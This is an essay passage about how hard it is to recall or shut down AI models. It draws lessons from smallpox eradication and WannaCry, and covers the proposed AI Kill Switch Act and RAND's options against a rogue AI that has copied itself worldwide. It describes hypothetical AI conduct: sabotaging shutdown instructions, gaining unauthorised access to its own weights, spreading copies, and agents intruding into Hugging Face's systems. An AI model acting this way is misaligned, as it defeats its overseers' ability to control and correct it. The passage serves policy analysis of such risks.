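The smallpox campaign had a vaccine that protected people for years after one dose, and a freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. Cases were easy to find because almost everyone who caught the virus developed a rash on the face and limbs. Patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. No animal carried the virus, so it couldn't return from the wild once it had stopped spreading between people.

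Health workers could stop smallpox outbreaks without vaccinating everybody. They searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The vaccine could still work a few days after exposure, because smallpox takes nearly two weeks to cause symptoms. This method stopped outbreaks in parts of West Africa where the share of immune people was well below the herd immunity threshold.

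Other diseases have been harder to eradicate. An early campaign against yellow fever failed because monkeys also carry the virus. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and still hasn't finished, partly because fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unnoticed.

An open-weight model is hard to recall because a copy on a private disk gives no outward sign until somebody uses it, and officials can't search every disk. It is also hard to defend against, because no single measure can protect people from it the way a vaccine protects them from a disease. People might use the model to break into computers, fake a voice or plan a fraud, and each of these needs a different defence.

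### WannaCry's kill switch

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address nobody had registered. He registered it for about $10 so that he could track the infections. The worm stopped whenever the address answered, so Hutchins had accidentally prevented most new infections. The worm's makers may have added this check to hide the worm from researchers, whose test systems often answer every request.

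The kill switch didn't unlock files that the worm had already encrypted or protect computers that couldn't reach the address. Versions without a working kill switch also appeared. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at several of TSMC's chip plants after staff connected a new machine without scanning it for viruses.

Defenders were lucky to find a kill switch in WannaCry, and they shouldn't expect one in a stolen or published AI model. A developer could add one, but anyone with the weights could probably remove it, as they can other built-in safeguards.

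Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the WannaCry attack. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free, so most of the damage came from delays in installing it. Many organisations were still slow to install the patch after WannaCry made front-page news around the world, and a worm called NotPetya used the same flaw just over six weeks after the attack.

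### Withdrawing a hosted model

A hosted model is much easier to recall. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline after the US government's order of 12 June 2026 and restored it about 18 days later. Because a withdrawal is reversible, a developer can act on fairly weak evidence, then restore the model if an investigation shows the fear was unfounded.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Programs the model wrote keep running, and rivals keep any models they trained on its answers. Withdrawal also stops customers' legitimate work, which gives companies a reason to hesitate.

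Even a developer may find it hard to stop its own model quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. OpenAI has overhauled its response system since the Hugging Face incident and is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation might have helped in June, when staff let a test run continue despite an alarm. But an automated system would have to produce few false alarms, or engineers would be tempted to turn it off.

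### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, in proportion to the danger.

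According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

*Five Things* says the bill doesn't define the loss of control that would justify an order. But Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the text defines it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Anadolu lists more specific triggers, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Officials would still have to decide whether one of these had happened, possibly with little evidence.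 Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when they may do it.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for four and a half days, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI could stop its models without an order, but it took too long to realise that they were responsible.

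A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to covering such a case. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its deployment, if the activity posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither bill could recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act applies to models that companies offer as a hosted service or through a programming interface, which are already the easiest to switch off.

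Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears that companies would only meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He also doubts that the government could use such a law to stop a cyberattack immediately. He is probably right about fast attacks, but the June order showed that officials can get a hosted model switched off when they have more time. They had to rely on a debatable reading of export law, so the main benefit of the Kill Switch Act might be clearer authority, with an explicit requirement to act proportionately.

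The bill has made little progress. When WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) appeared in mid-September, the House had only that week to act before it left for the midterm elections. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress arrived on 3 January 2027. After that, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws, but President Trump, who would have to sign them, has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

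### If copies were running everywhere

An order to a developer would do little against an AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, examines three ways in which the United States might respond quickly and alone. He assumes an extreme emergency, in which the AI has spread around the world, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. He describes the cost of each option but doesn't put a price on it:

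| Option | Why it might fail | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the ground | Buildings may protect the computers | Electricity and communications over large areas, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI may find other routes | Disruption to finance, industry, public safety and the response itself |
| Releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI | The rogue AI may defeat them | People might lose control of the tools too |

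A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it tenfold, and many data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need

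150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

If a country set off nuclear weapons to disable an AI with electromagnetic pulses, other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived on shielded machines, the pulses would also have destroyed the power and communications people needed to fight it.

The most practical way to shut down the internet may be through the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The US government could instead order the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, but most of them are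 probably outside the United States.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove the existing copies and organise this without the internet.

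The third option uses two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A tool that people can reliably control may not be independent enough to defeat the rogue AI. But its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever computing power it could find. Freitas's plan against grey goo avoided part of this control problem because its defensive machines could not copy themselves.

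Vermeer concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such an emergency and agree on a joint response beforehand. His pessimism applies to a worldwide emergency, though. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better whenever the targets are known.

Local measures depend on knowing where the copies are and who started them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise simulated a White House meeting about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026.

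### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that as leading models become cheaper to match, stopping a capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls on computing. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare defences. For example, if leading models began to give real help with biological weapons, governments could use the buffer to improve DNA screening and outbreak detection.

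The buffer is useful only if somebody notices that it has started. Developers have to test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find to the people who need to prepare. Those people may run a hospital or a water company and know little about AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts defences into those that make harmful use less likely, those that stop the use from causing harm, and those that limit the damage afterwards. With ransomware such as WannaCry, police can arrest the criminals, a hospital can patch its computers, and backups let the hospital recover its files without paying. None of these measures requires control of the model the criminal used. Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a cycle, in which people identify a risk, respond to it, and learn from the results.

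Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should aim mainly at resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their view, restricting AI to a few companies would leave everyone more exposed if one of those companies failed, and would give fewer people the chance to develop defences. They also argue that a model is often the wrong place for a safeguard. A model that writes an email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender's history and the links in the message.

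Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for phishing and less well for rare, enormous harms, where society may not be able to learn from early mistakes. They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new technology. If they are right, organisations will be slow to adopt new defences too, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears.

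### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer lasts roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the research organisation Epoch AI put this lag at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated an overall lag of four months. Because the earlier estimate is a range across tasks, comparing it with this single figure doesn't show exactly how much the lag has shrunk. For cyber tasks, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months.

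The most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread. In July 2026, according to *Five Things*, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the top American models. It never achieved the most serious result, which was to make the browser run any code the attacker chose, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Nobody can work out from a score of zero how many months remain before this ability spreads, because models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

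The buffer would end at once if somebody stole and published a leading model's weights. It might last longer for abilities that need more hardware than most people can afford. A developer can also lengthen it by giving defenders access to a model before releasing it to everyone else.

### How quickly people patch

In April 2026 the British government published a survey in which 34% of businesses had a rule to install security patches within a fortnight, according to IBTimes UK. This suggests that most businesses don't require fast patching, though many computers update themselves, so some of the other 66% may still patch quickly, and the 34% may not always follow their rule. The fortnight dates from a time when skilled people needed weeks to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, now wants organisations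 to patch internet-facing devices as soon as a patch arrives, even at the risk of an outage.

Defenders have to fit several jobs into the buffer. Somebody has to find the flaw and write a patch before anyone can install it. Suppose that the buffer lasts B days, the patch takes d days to produce, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive it every h days. When the buffer ends, the share still vulnerable is

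2^(−(B − d)/h)

In 2024 the telecommunications company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. With h = 55, the formula gives:

| Length of buffer | Patch ready at the start | Patch ready after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 22% still vulnerable | 47% still vulnerable |
| 7 months (210 days) | 7% still vulnerable | 15% still vulnerable |

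The formula probably underestimates how long the last few computers stay unpatched, because some organisations never patch. But it shows that a four-month buffer is useful mainly if people find the flaws early. Patching the most exposed computers first also helps. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritise patches by risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

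Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI can speed up this comparison, so anyone who delays installing a patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

### Whether software favours defenders

An optimist might argue that software favours defenders because a fix costs as little to copy as an attack. In the cost formula for copies, F is the one-time cost of finding and repairing the flaw, and c, the cost of copying the repair to each computer, is almost zero. Vaccines are different because a manufacturer has to make every dose and someone has to inject it.

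The argument is strong for systems that one company updates centrally. When an email provider improves its filter, it protects all its users at once. Browsers and phones install many updates automatically. For such systems, defenders may even have the advantage, because the company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it.

Central updates can spread quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A good update could have reached those computers just as quickly. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and disruption at airlines and hospitals lasted for days. Such accidents give organisations good reason to test updates before installing them, but testing uses up some of the buffer.

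The argument is much weaker for old equipment. A hospital scanner may outlast the manufacturer's support for its software, and a factory may have to stop production to update a controller. In these cases, c includes the cost of testing, lost working time or a new machine. If the equipment can work offline, the owner may reasonably disconnect it from the network instead.

People can't download protection against a new pathogen the way they download a software patch. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses of the various vaccines, and health services had to deliver them. If an AI model helped somebody make a new pathogen, a four-month buffer would be too short for a response at that speed, even if doctors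 knew from the first day which pathogen to expect. Preparations that work against many pathogens, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, would be more useful because people can make them in advance.

Institutions also adapt slowly. If AI can imitate customers' voices, every bank that identifies people by voice has to choose another method, change its systems and retrain its staff. Courts have to decide how to treat recordings that might be fake. No vendor can make these changes for all of them with a software update, and changing the law can take longer still. On 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee after just over four months before Congress, about as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag.
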